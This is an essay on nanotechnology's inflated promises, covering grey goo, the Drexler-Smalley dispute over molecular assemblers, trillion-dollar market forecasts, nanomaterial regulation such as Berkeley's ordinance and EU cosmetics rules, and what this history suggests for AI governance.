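# Nanotechnology's inflated promises, the regulation that followed, and what they predict for AI governance

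## The argument from nanotechnology to AI

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Around the year 2000, politicians and investors promoted it as the next industrial revolution, while some technologists and campaigners feared it might cause a catastrophe. Governments funded a great deal of research, started safety programmes and, some years later, wrote rules for products that contain very small particles. The excitement and most of the alarm then faded.

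People now cite the episode as a warning in debates about artificial intelligence. In its simplest form, the argument is that exaggerated claims about nanotechnology led to costly rules aimed at the wrong things, and that AI will get similar rules because people are exaggerating about it too. Judging this argument requires a little physics, some history, and clearer definitions of exaggeration and bad regulation.

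### Why small particles behave differently

The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the US government's coordinated research programme, places the field between approximately 1 and 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications", in *About Nanotechnology*. These limits are a convention, and Dionne sets the upper limit at 1,000 nanometres in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft.

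Geometry accounts for much of the unusual behaviour. A cube with sides of length L has a surface area of 6L² and a volume of L³, so its surface per unit of volume is 6/L, which grows as the cube shrinks. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *What Is So Special about "Nano"?* illustrates this with one cubic centimetre of material. A single block has 6 square centimetres of surface, and the same material divided into one-millimetre cubes has 60. Divided into 10²¹ cubes one nanometre across, it has 6,000 square metres, more than a football field. More surface means more contact with the surroundings, which can greatly speed up chemical reactions. This is why modern catalytic converters need far less precious metal than older ones.

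In a small enough particle, quantum effects also make the energies available to an electron depend on the particle's size, which changes properties such as colour. Nanoscale gold can look red or purple. Particles of cadmium selenide, a semiconductor, glow blue when very small and red when somewhat larger.

All this was awkward for regulators, because chemical law has mostly identified substances by their composition. If fine particles of a substance behave differently from a lump of it, regulators may learn little about the particles from a safety test on the lump. In 2021 Klaessig compared nanotechnology with biotechnology. He found that the promise of "unique phenomena" challenged regulatory practice, whereas the claims for biotechnology products often grew out of ideas that researchers and regulators had both met in their education. Promoters who announce that matter behaves in new ways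 at some scale also give a reason, perhaps without meaning to, to check whether it is safe.

### Two technologies under one name

The word "nanotechnology" has covered two different things. One is the making of nanomaterials, which contain or consist of nanoscale particles or structures. Chemists and engineers make these in bulk, and by the early 2000s manufacturers were using them in sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. The other is molecular manufacturing, a proposal to build products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines called assemblers, which no one had built by 2000.

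The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the term "nanotechnology" in 1974 for the very precise machining of surfaces. The American engineer Eric Drexler made it famous by using it, from 1986, for molecular manufacturing, a vision he traced to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. In *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, a background paper for a working group of Britain's Royal Society, Drexler (2003) complained that researchers had since applied the term to loosely related work on small parts and particles. He argued that the public's main fears still came from the idea of molecular manufacturing. He suggested calling that "zettatechnology" instead, but hardly anyone adopted the name.

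Drexler was a party to the quarrel. Jones (2011), a physicist who worked in the field and advised a funding agency, also writes from the inside, but his account in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* is less tidy. He describes nanotechnology as a socio-political project more than a new science. Researchers in colloid chemistry, molecular electronics, semiconductor physics and other established fields aligned themselves with it once the name brought serious funding. Fields that already had products gave credibility to those that had mainly promises, and gained some of their glamour in return.

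The confusion reached Congress. In 2003 it passed an act that increased federal spending on nanotechnology, and The New Atlantis (2004) argued that the act's supporters believed they were investing in Drexler's version. One congressman spoke of moving to "an age of self-replication". But a late change to the bill replaced a planned study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which scientists had already achieved. An industry group had lobbied to remove the original study. So the claim that nanotechnology was overhyped or overregulated means little until one knows which nanotechnology the speaker has in mind.

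### A short chronology

- **1986.** Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*, which popularises the word and describes assemblers that could copy themselves.
- **January 2000.** President Bill Clinton announces the NNI. Its funding starts in 2001.
- **2000 to 2004.** Public alarm grows, in part over "grey goo", the scenario in which self-copying assemblers run out of control and consume living matter. Some critics call for a moratorium on research. By 2004 a member of the Royal Society's working group can write in Physics World that hardly a week passes without a new scare story or a new breakthrough.
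- **December 2006.** Berkeley, California, starts to require businesses and researchers to disclose the nanoparticles they make or use. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *City of Berkeley's Ordinance Regulating Nanotechnology Raises Key Issues* (2006) calls it the first local ordinance of its kind in the United States.
- **November 2009.** The European Union adopts a cosmetics law under which, from 2013, companies must notify the European Commission of nanomaterials in their products and put the word "nano" beside them in the ingredients list, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Cosmetic products. Recast* (2009).
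- **By 2011.** The word is losing its pull. Jones writes that nanotechnology's star is perhaps fading.

Work on nanotechnology continued after public interest in the term declined. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer with a degree in the subject, points out that Google searches for "nanotechnology" have fallen for two decades while searches for things it made possible have risen, including the lipid nanoparticles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Federal funding also continued. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* lists a request of $1.45 billion for that year and a total of nearly $47 billion since 2001.

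### Claims, backlash and misdirected rules

A *capability claim* is about what a technology can do, or will do by some date, and a *risk claim* is about the harm it does or could do. Clinton made two capability claims in January 2000, when he promised devices that would translate foreign languages as fast as people talk, and "molecular computers the size of a teardrop". Grey goo was a risk claim. The two kinds reinforce each other, because a machine that could build anything, including itself, would be both promising and threatening. Jones noticed that even nanotechnology's opponents implicitly accepted its promoters' view of how sweeping its effects would be.

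An *inflated claim* goes beyond the evidence available when someone makes it, whether or not it later comes true. Phones now translate speech more or less as people talk, as Clinton promised in 2000, but nobody carries the teardrop-sized molecular computer he also promised. Whether either promise was inflated depends on what researchers could show when he made it.

A *backlash* is a hostile reaction by the public, campaigners, funders or lawmakers that results in bans, restrictions, cuts or new burdens. Protests that change nothing do not count, nor does public funding for safety research. In *Nanotechnology – Hype vs Promise*, the NNI acknowledged that some people worried about over-promotion and said it was funding research into environmental impacts. This responded to concern but put no burden on anyone who made or sold a nanomaterial.

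A *misdirected rule* can have the wrong target, weight or timing. Berkeley's nanotechnology ordinance may have had the wrong target. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Berkeley puts nanotechnology under hazardous materials law* (2006), the ordinance was prompted by a plan for a nanotechnology centre at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. But the laboratory comes under the federal Energy Department, and city law does not bind it. If the laboratory was the worry, the ordinance missed its target. City officials said that they mostly had start-ups and small businesses in mind, which the ordinance did cover. Critics of AI policy also object to the choice of target. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) objected that the state's advisers wanted to regulate advanced AI models when they should have targeted particular applications.

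A rule has the wrong weight when it is too heavy or too light for the harm. Chemistry World's *Widely-reported EPA regulations won't focus on nanoparticles* raised the concern in 2006 that an expensive "nanohazard" labelling programme might be meaningless, so firms would bear the cost without informing buyers. A rule that required only a company's name and address would be too light if the material damaged people's lungs.

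In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) urged policymakers to hold off on new rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images from prompts, until what they called the hysteria had died down. They feared rules that come too early. People who warn about panics seldom mention that rules can also come too late, such as ten years after a harmful product went on sale.

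### The argument in six premises

Writers on AI tend to supply one half of the argument or the other. Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing?* appeared in the week in January 2025 when a cheap Chinese chatbot knocked $600 billion off the value of the chipmaker Nvidia. It set a venture capitalist's talk of nanotechnology as a new Industrial Revolution beside similar talk about AI from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its subject was investment, and it drew no lesson about regulation. The regulatory half comes from pieces about AI alone. Kaushik and Korda (2023), in *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, held that exaggeration gets in the way of good policy on both immediate and catastrophic risks. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from a Washington think tank, put it more bluntly: "exaggerated fear can lead to bad policy". Joined together and spelled out, the two halves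 make this argument:

1. People made inflated claims about nanotechnology.
2. A strong reaction followed, in regulation and in funding.
3. That reaction was costly and misdirected.
4. The inflated claims caused it.
5. People are making inflated claims about AI in the same way.
6. No other difference between the two cases breaks the comparison.

Therefore AI governance will be misdirected.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If a reader thinks each premise is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If a premise failed, AI governance could still turn out to be misdirected, but nanotechnology would no longer be the reason to expect it. Each premise therefore needs its own test.

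The first claim has the most support from people who were there. Harper, who sold market research on the field, recalls inflated numbers and companies with "more narrative than revenue" in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*. The second and third are in dispute. Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired the US government's working group on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology, argues with a co-author in The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI* that the field largely "got it right". They say that standards, partnerships and early talks with critics helped nanotechnology thrive, and that AI developers should do the same. Maynard is assessing work he had a large part in, so his verdict needs checking. If it is correct, though, the precedent supports early and broad governance of AI, which is close to the opposite of the warning.

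The fourth premise has to explain why the Berkeley ordinance and the European cosmetics law deal with particles and do not mention assemblers, even though grey goo was the most extravagant of the fears. Lawmakers had a more ordinary reason to act, since finely divided materials can be more reactive and nobody was sure what they did in the body. Maynard and his co-author also recall that people in nanotechnology were anxious not to repeat the recent public revolt against genetically modified crops.

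On the last two premises, Harper sees a real similarity in how broadly the two terms are used. "AI" now covers data-centre chips, call-centre software and military systems, much as "nanotechnology" once covered sunscreen and semiconductors, and a claim that is inflated for one of these may be modest for another. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* focuses more on the differences. Long-term public funding sustained nanotechnology through its disappointments, while AI's funding is mostly private and at least ten times as large. Companies could also drop the word "nano" and keep selling the product, which is harder for AI companies because the name of their field is itself the promise. These differences mainly affect what happens to investors if expectations collapse. A more important difference for regulation may be that chemical safety laws and agencies to apply them already existed when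 nanomaterials arrived, while AI had no single counterpart to either.

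## Molecular assemblers and grey goo

The boldest claims about nanotechnology, both hopeful and fearful, were about the assembler, a machine nobody had built. Whether those claims were inflated depends on the evidence at the time. Chemists and engineers could show a good deal about the molecular machinery of living cells but very little about artificial machines of the same size.

### From ribosomes to assemblers

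Drexler wrote in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that ordinary technology handles atoms in "unruly herds". A chemist who stirs two substances together cannot choose where their molecules will meet. If a molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, stirring will seldom replace a particular one without affecting the others. The largest molecules that chemists could then build to a complex plan were chains, because each new piece could attach only at the end.

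Cells make proteins with the ribosome, a molecular machine made of protein and RNA. It reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order given. Drexler took this as proof that programmable molecular machines were possible, and he sketched a route from the ribosome to more powerful machines.

Biochemists would begin by learning to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, and would make simple machines from them. Such a machine would hold a large molecule and bring a small one against it so that the two bonded only at the chosen spot, a technique called positional control. By repeating this step under programmed instructions, the machine could build a solid object. Proteins fail when they get too dry or too hot, so engineers would then use the protein machines to make tougher ones out of ceramic, metal or diamond. Drexler called these second-generation machines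 assemblers. They would work in acid or in a vacuum, use highly reactive molecules as tools, and bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, including more assemblers.

In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler replaced the free-standing robot with a desktop factory. Specialised machines sit in fixed positions, conveyor belts carry parts between them, and arms make about a million placements a second. Small machines make blocks, and larger machines join them into bigger blocks. Drexler uses a car as an example, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If robots assembled the car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots assembled each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on, only ten levels of assembly would separate the car from its molecules.

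Drexler anticipated several objections in 1986. One was that heat makes molecules jiggle, which might spoil precise work. He answered that some cells copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion operations, helped by enzymes that proofread the copy. Another was that evolution would have produced assemblers if they were useful. He replied that life cannot shut down to replace its old systems. These answers give good reason to believe that molecular machines can work, since some do, but weaker reason to believe in the particular machines he wanted. A ribosome joins amino acids in water, and Drexler himself noted that no cell makes diamond fibre.

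Drexler concluded that assemblers "definitely are feasible" and that the technology would sweep the world within ten to fifty years. The first claim was inflated because it treated an engineering programme with several unsolved steps as settled. Drexler was more careful elsewhere in the book. As Freitas and Merkle point out, the phrase "universal assembler" appears only in a section heading, and he wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

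### The arithmetic of copying

The proposal included assemblers that could copy themselves because a single one would be too slow. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms. An arm that placed a million atoms a second would need some 19 billion years to place them all, which is longer than the age of the universe. Making anything a person could hold would take an enormous number of arms, and the obvious way to get them was to have assemblers build more assemblers.

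Freitas and Merkle reproduce the example from *Engines of Creation* that made this sound alarming. Suppose a replicator has one billion atoms, counting its arms, its computer and the device that reads its instructions, and that it places one million atoms a second. It copies itself in 10⁹ ÷ 10⁶ = 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. If each copy sets to work at once, the number of replicators after *t* seconds is

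N = 2^(t/1,000).

If the atoms are mostly carbon, one replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the totals run as follows.

| Time elapsed | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg |
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 30 hours | 108 | 3 × 10³² | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ kg, more than all living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 7 × 10²⁴ kg, more than the Earth |

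A population of self-replicating assemblers would weigh about as much as a grain of sand after ten hours, and more than all living things on Earth a day later. Anyone who waited for visible evidence of trouble would have very little time to act.

The outcomes in the last rows cannot happen, as Drexler acknowledged, because his replicator was floating in a bottle of chemicals that would run out long before then. The formula assumes unlimited raw material and energy, no waste heat and no breakdowns. Some bacteria double about as fast, but their growth stops when they run out of food they can digest. The danger therefore depended on whether a replicator could survive outside the bottle, and what it could live on there.

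### How the fear spread

Later in the same book, Drexler suggested that a replicator could live on almost anything, and that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He called this "gray goo" to emphasize that replicators could win without being superior in any way that people value. The idea took up two paragraphs and a note. It reached a wider audience through the magazine *Omni* in November 1986, but then mostly interested enthusiasts until the spring of 2000.

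That April the magazine *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, by Joy (2000), the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He was worried about nanotechnology, genetic engineering and intelligent robots, the last of which he thought possible by 2030. He had liked Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy reread Drexler and judged that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". He added that grey goo could come from a simple laboratory accident.

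The inference was weak. In molecular electronics, single molecules serve as the parts of a circuit, and a molecule that switches a current is a long way from a machine that builds other molecules. Joy expected profits from molecular electronics to fund progress on assemblers, which was a guess about investment. But his standing gave the guess weight. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay before it reached the newsstands, described him as an "unlikely prophet" and one of the nation's leading technical authorities. Joy wanted scientists to consider giving up some lines of research altogether. That October, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* that the developments were inevitable, and called instead for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight (Kurzweil, 2000).

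*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculates how fast replicators could convert the living world into copies of themselves. It puts the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, 23% of it carbon, and assumes a stripped-down replicator of 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed the process, the conversion would take roughly 10,000 seconds, or under three hours.

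Several things would slow the replicators down. If they drifted on the wind at ten metres a second, they would need more than three weeks to spread around the globe from a single point, although an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes. The designs of the time needed more sulphur than living tissue supplies, which might make copying take up to 41 times as long. Heat was the most important limit. Freitas assumed that the machines would need about 100 million joules for every kilogram of material they processed, so a conversion completed in 10,000 seconds would release heat about 70 times as fast as the Earth receives it from the sun. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months, and Freitas thought that people would notice this much warming at once and have time to respond.

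Freitas also judged that such machines were highly unlikely to arise by accident, since a replicator able to digest every kind of living matter would need long and deliberate design. Sabotage remained possible, and he recommended satellites to watch for hot spots, research on defences and an immediate international moratorium on self-sufficient artificial replicators. He worked for Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, so he had some interest in a reassuring answer, but his call for a moratorium suggests he was not merely an apologist. His reassurance also depended on defenders keeping watch and owning fleets of nanorobots, which were as hypothetical as the threat.

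The grey goo story spread further than his equations. Novelists had taken up the idea, according to University of Toronto Magazine, and Michael Crichton's 2002 bestseller *Prey* featured swarms of evolving flying robots. In 2003 Prince Charles, then heir to the British throne, asked the Royal Society to look into the environmental and social risks of nanotechnology, and newspapers reported his request as a story about grey goo. He wrote the following year that he had never used the expression and did not believe in the scenario. The Royal Society's report, published in July 2004, concluded that self-copying machines were too far in the future to concern regulators.

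Famous people voiced the fear, but it never became a mass movement. In *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, Nerlich (2018) describes the "dramatic nanophobia" of Joy's essay but notes that the public outcry academics had expected never came. She leaves open whether the public consultation of those years prevented an outcry or made no difference.

By then Drexler had backed away from the term "grey goo", and he told *Nature* that he wished he had never used it. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that molecular manufacturing did not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild. A factory with fixed machinery would be simpler and more efficient, and it could not run loose. The announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), added that talk of runaway machines had long hampered rational debate. It conceded that runaway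 replicators remained possible in theory, but Drexler now thought deliberate misuse of the technology was the greater danger. The factory design had been in print since 1992, so Joy's readers were frightened by a machine that Drexler had already replaced with a safer one.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

While the public worried that assemblers might replicate out of control, the chemist Richard Smalley argued that they could never exist. Smalley, of Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms. He said *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. His argument, published in *Scientific American* in September 2001, can be put in five steps.

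1. When molecules react, the behaviour of each atom depends on all the others close to it.
2. To control the reaction, an assembler must control all those atoms at once, which takes many manipulator arms.
3. The "fingers" of the arms are themselves made of atoms, and a space about a nanometre wide has no room for so many. This is the problem of fat fingers.
4. The atom being moved will often stick to the finger that holds it, so the machine cannot let go of it in the right place. This is the problem of sticky fingers.
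5. Both problems are fundamental, so self-copying mechanical assemblers are impossible.

Drexler and several colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, replied later that year. They rejected the second step because many reactions need only two reactants, and a machine can fix one to a surface and carry the other on a single tip. Experimenters had already moved and bonded molecules this way with scanning tunnelling microscopes, whose needles can end in a single atom. Drexler's group agreed that sticking would spoil some reactions, but said a designer could choose others. They also argued that neither problem can be fundamental, because the ribosome builds proteins to order in every living cell and suffers from neither.

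This answers Smalley's published argument, because one working counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility, and every human body contains trillions of ribosomes. Smalley more or less accepted the point in an exchange between the two men that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003. He agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes as chemists know them work in water. Biology builds a great variety of things in water, but it cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials that modern industry depends on. Assemblers that used enzymes would therefore be limited to the materials of biology, and assemblers that worked dry would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

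Drexler said that the machines in *Nanosystems* used no enzymes or solvent. They controlled reactions mechanically, by keeping molecules apart until they were supposed to meet. He added that his analysis had stood up to ten years of scrutiny. Smalley wrote back that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as one wishes, and that most such attempts would give the wrong product. He accused Drexler of living in a "pretend world" where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them.

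By this point Drexler and Smalley disagreed less than their tone suggested. Both accepted that molecular machines exist and that controlling the position of molecules can guide a reaction. They differed over how many useful reactions would work in a dry machine, and neither had much evidence. The ribosome could not settle the question because it works in water. Drexler had calculations for structures that no laboratory could make. Smalley's experience with reactions that don't go as planned gave his doubts some support but did not prove them.

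Each man also accused the other of harming the field. Smalley, who had founded a company to sell carbon nanotubes, feared that nanotechnology would lose public support because of scare stories about self-copying robots. Drexler, whose Foresight Institute promoted discussion of molecular manufacturing, answered that serious long-term risks were a reason for more research.

### The 2006 review and the state of the idea

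The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered the question in *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 review of the NNI. Its committee sided with neither man. It did not find molecular manufacturing impossible, and it accepted that one could make theoretical calculations about such systems. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict how many kinds of reaction the systems could carry out, how fast they would run, how often they would make errors or how efficient they would be. It also found that nobody could say which line of research would lead to them. The committee advised funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the abstract models.

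The funders' case was reasonable, since a public agency with a limited budget does better to pay for experiments that can fail than for designs that no one can yet test. Drexler complained that this reasoning was circular. He had written in 2003 that "the dangerous illusion that it is infeasible" was holding back American progress in molecular manufacturing, and without money there would be no demonstrations to dispel that illusion. Congress gave his complaint some support when it dropped a planned feasibility study from its 2003 act. Still, he could publish his work, and private backers could fund it. The Department of Energy later funded a little work under the more modest name of atomically precise manufacturing. Nearly all the rest of the federal nanotechnology money went to materials, electronics and medicine.

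As of late 2026 nobody has built an assembler, though parts of the route to one exist. Drexler's proposed first step was to design proteins that fold as intended, which some biochemists then despaired of doing. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for achieving it. The 2016 prize went to three chemists who had made molecules with moving parts, such as rotors and shuttles. None of these molecules builds a solid object atom by atom, let alone a copy of itself.

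Joy's twenty-year forecast expired in 2020. Drexler's forecast of ten to fifty years runs until 2036, so it has not yet failed, but such a wide range was little help to anyone deciding when to regulate.

### Ban it, classify it or let researchers get on with it

Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, compared three policies: prohibition, restriction to the military, and modest regulation alongside open civilian research. Reynolds, a law professor, preferred the third, which is unsurprising given that a free-market think tank had published an earlier version of his article. His arguments still deserve attention because he took molecular assemblers seriously and asked how a law about them would work in practice.

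He saw four problems with prohibition. First, the ban would be hard to define. A ban on building assemblers would not cover most of the research that leads to them, while a broader ban would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Second, violations would be easy to hide. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and a conspicuous plant, but nanotechnologists worked with computers and with microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. Third, officials would have to approve any research close to the forbidden area, which would slow honest scientists and miss secretive ones. Fourth, the ban would have to be perfect. If it stopped 99.999% of the work and a few rogue states did the rest, those states would have a monopoly on a powerful technology and everyone else would lack a defence.

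That last argument works only if the technology is as powerful as Drexler said. Reynolds opposed a ban, but he shared its supporters' estimate of what assemblers could do. If that estimate was too high, there was no reason for either the ban or the race against rogue states.

Military control had a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Reynolds retells the story of a scientist who, after leaving the weapons programme, did some calculations in his own laboratory that he thought were sensitive. In 1953 he wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to ask for a safe to keep them in. The letter caused turmoil because he had no security clearance, so producing the calculations had been illegal. Reynolds expected worse trouble with nanotechnology because the knowledge was more widespread and experiments were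 easier to start. Secrecy would also make the machines less safe, because fewer people would be looking for faults, and it might leave the Pentagon in charge of a cure for cancer.

Reynolds's preferred model was the early regulation of genetic engineering. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily paused some experiments, met at Asilomar in California and drafted safety guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health turned into conditions for the research it funded. The rules became looser as the feared epidemics failed to appear. For assemblers, Reynolds suggested laboratory containment and replicators that depend on some ingredient missing from the natural environment. He also suggested encrypting the replicators' instructions, so that a random change would produce nonsense instead of a new strain. The Foresight Institute had already drafted similar voluntary guidelines after a workshop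 in 1999, including a proposal that insurers give discounts to developers who complied.

Reynolds admitted that the real danger was abuse, not accident, and that licences and built-in safeguards would not stop a determined offender. His scheme therefore offered less protection against the deliberate attack that worried both him and Freitas than against the accident that Freitas had found very unlikely.

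It hardly mattered, because no government adopted any of the three for assemblers. The Foresight guidelines remained voluntary, and the moratorium Freitas wanted never came. Reynolds had warned that Congress tends to learn about new technologies from overheated press coverage and then legislate in haste. By the end of 2003, Joy's essay, Crichton's novel and Prince Charles had all raised fears about nanotechnology, but Congress passed a law to spend more on nanotechnology research.

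## Nanomaterials: forecasts, products and toxicity

While Drexler and Smalley argued about assemblers, most of nanotechnology's funders wanted products such as stronger materials, smaller transistors and drugs that reach the right cells. Claims about these are easier to judge, because companies later sold the products and toxicologists tested some of them on animals.

### Ten minutes at the White House

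Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research, did more than anyone else to bring the NNI about. In *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Roco (2007) recalls that he had ten minutes at the White House on 11 March 1999 to propose a programme with a first-year budget of half a billion dollars. More than two dozen other topics were competing for priority in the same budget, and few experts thought nanotechnology had even a small chance. The officials discussed his proposal for about two hours.

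Roco then had five months to persuade five or six agencies to call nanotechnology a "top" priority. *Traversing Technology Trajectories* (Klaessig, 2021) reports how he described his method at a 2019 meeting. He approached a senior person at each agency, such as an under secretary or the chief scientist, and offered a "surprise" to spark the imagination. "If it's an improvement people are not interested," he said. He told NASA that rockets could be 30% lighter, and he told the National Institutes of Health about changing the body's metabolism. Each claim was backed by some preliminary material from a small project at the agency.

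The method worked. In November 1999 the White House budget office recommended nanotechnology as the only new research initiative for 2001. Federal spending on it rose from $270 million in 2000 to $489 million in 2001.

A *promissory claim* is a claim of future success made to win money before the evidence exists. Klaessig, who represented his employer on a chemical industry panel about nanotechnology, is lenient about Roco's early promissory claims, because the officials knew they were hearing a budget pitch and nobody could test the claims without funding. He thinks the harm began later, when NSF workshops took up "enhancing human intelligence" and Roco put market forecasts into his public talks. That seems fair to the people involved. Still, someone looking for surprises will find more exaggerations than someone looking for improvements, and much of what nanotechnology has delivered since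 has been improvement.

Clinton (2000) announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative on 21 January in *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California*. He asked the audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel but much lighter, a memory device the size of a sugar cube holding everything in the Library of Congress, and tests that could find tumours of just a few cells. He said some of these goals would take "20 or more years", which was why the government had to pay for them. The White House announcement (NITRD, 2000) compared nanotechnology to the transistor and the Internet. In July, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) built on a budget document subtitled "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution".

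### Counting to a trillion

The best-known forecast also came from the NSF in 2000. According to Roco (2003), *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology*, products in which nanotechnology played "a key role" would be worth more than $1 trillion a year worldwide by 2015, and making them would require about 2 million workers. The forecasters had talked to experts at large companies in the United States, Japan and Europe with research programmes in the field. Such experts know their own projects well but are seldom pessimistic about them.

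The total depended heavily on what the forecasters counted. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars at $30,000 each, and every car has a $50 scratch-resistant nanoparticle coating in place of an ordinary $40 one. An analyst could report any of three figures for the "nanotechnology market".

| Basis of the count | Annual sales | Workers, at $500,000 of sales each |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cars | $30 billion | 60,000 |
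| Coatings | $50 million | 100 |
| Extra spending on coatings | $10 million | 20 |

The largest figure is 600 times the middle one, although the cars and the coating are the same. The last column uses a rate of about $500,000 per worker, which *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco, 2023) gives as the basis of Roco's workforce estimates. A trillion dollars divided by $500,000 is 2 million, so the jobs forecast was probably the sales forecast converted at this rate. Roco also suggested in 2003 that there could be 7 million jobs overall, assuming that each nanotechnology worker would create work for another 2.5 people, as had happened in information technology.

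Some market analysts did count the full price of a car as nanotechnology revenue. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) describes a 2004 study by the consultancy Lux Research, which followed a "value chain" from raw nanoparticles, through coatings and chips, to finished goods such as cars and computers. Lux put the total for 2004 at $158 billion, but 92% of that came from established materials and processes, including ordinary microchips and metal alloys. New nanotechnology accounted for less than $13 billion, of which $12 billion was the price of finished products. The new materials and components therefore brought in about $1 billion at most.

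Lux nevertheless predicted sales of $2.6 trillion for 2014, or 15% of the world's manufacturing output. It expected the value added by products with new nanotechnology to be much smaller, at $920 billion. The National Research Council committee could not verify the basis for any of these estimates. It also pointed out that new products destroy jobs as well as create them. A better lubricant, for example, would reduce the work for mechanics.

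Some people in the business objected at the time. Harper founded the consultancy Cientifica, whose *Nanotechnology Opportunity Report* of 2003 argued that the phrase "nanotechnology market" meant almost nothing if it covered semiconductors, cosmetics, solar cells and drug delivery. These industries have different customers and take different amounts of time to bring products to market. A total that includes computer chips doesn't help someone with a new coating find buyers. Harper calls the trillion-dollar figure a trap, though he admits such forecasts created opportunities. Cientifica made its money by explaining the field to confused clients, so it had a reason to stress the confusion, but the car example suggests it was right.

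*The long view of nanotechnology development* (Roco, 2011) put the market at about $250 billion in 2009, roughly on course to meet the forecast. Roco later wrote that the market passed $1 trillion in 2013, two years early, and reached about $3 trillion in 2020. By then he was counting products for which nanotechnology was "a condition for competitiveness". He included the full revenue of the first device or system that contained the nanoscale part, because he found it difficult to separate out the part's value.

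In Roco's estimates, sales grew 53% a year from 2010 to 2013, from $335 billion to $1,190 billion, but only 14% a year from 2013 to 2020. A change in what the surveys counted seems a more likely explanation than sales really growing this way. The forecast had a date and a number but no fixed rule for what belonged in the total, so it would have been hard to prove wrong.

### What companies sold

Chips are the largest clear success. Roco estimates that by 2020 those with features smaller than 100 nanometres brought in about $350 billion of the semiconductor industry's $410 billion in revenue. Counting the whole product is reasonable here, since a modern processor would be useless with transistors a thousand times larger. Whether the NNI deserves the credit is less clear, because chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades and already planned to go below 100 nanometres when Clinton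 spoke.

Quantum dots are semiconductor particles whose colour depends on their size. Manufacturers now use them in television screens to turn blue light into pure reds and greens. They were discovered in the early 1980s, and three scientists shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their discovery and development.

The lipid nanoparticle has probably done the most good. It is a ball of fatty molecules, roughly 100 nanometres across, that carries the messenger RNA in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines against Covid-19. Bare RNA breaks down quickly in the body and has trouble entering cells. The particle protects the RNA until a cell takes it into an acidic compartment. There, some of the lipids gain a positive charge, which helps break open the compartment and release the RNA. The cell uses the RNA to make a viral protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. Neither Clinton's examples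 nor the possible applications Roco listed in 2007 included vaccines.

Medicines with nanoscale ingredients had been around for a long time. According to Klaessig, the US Food and Drug Administration received 359 submissions for such drugs between 1970 and 2015. About 15% of those that companies proposed to test on people eventually won approval, a slightly higher share than for other drugs.

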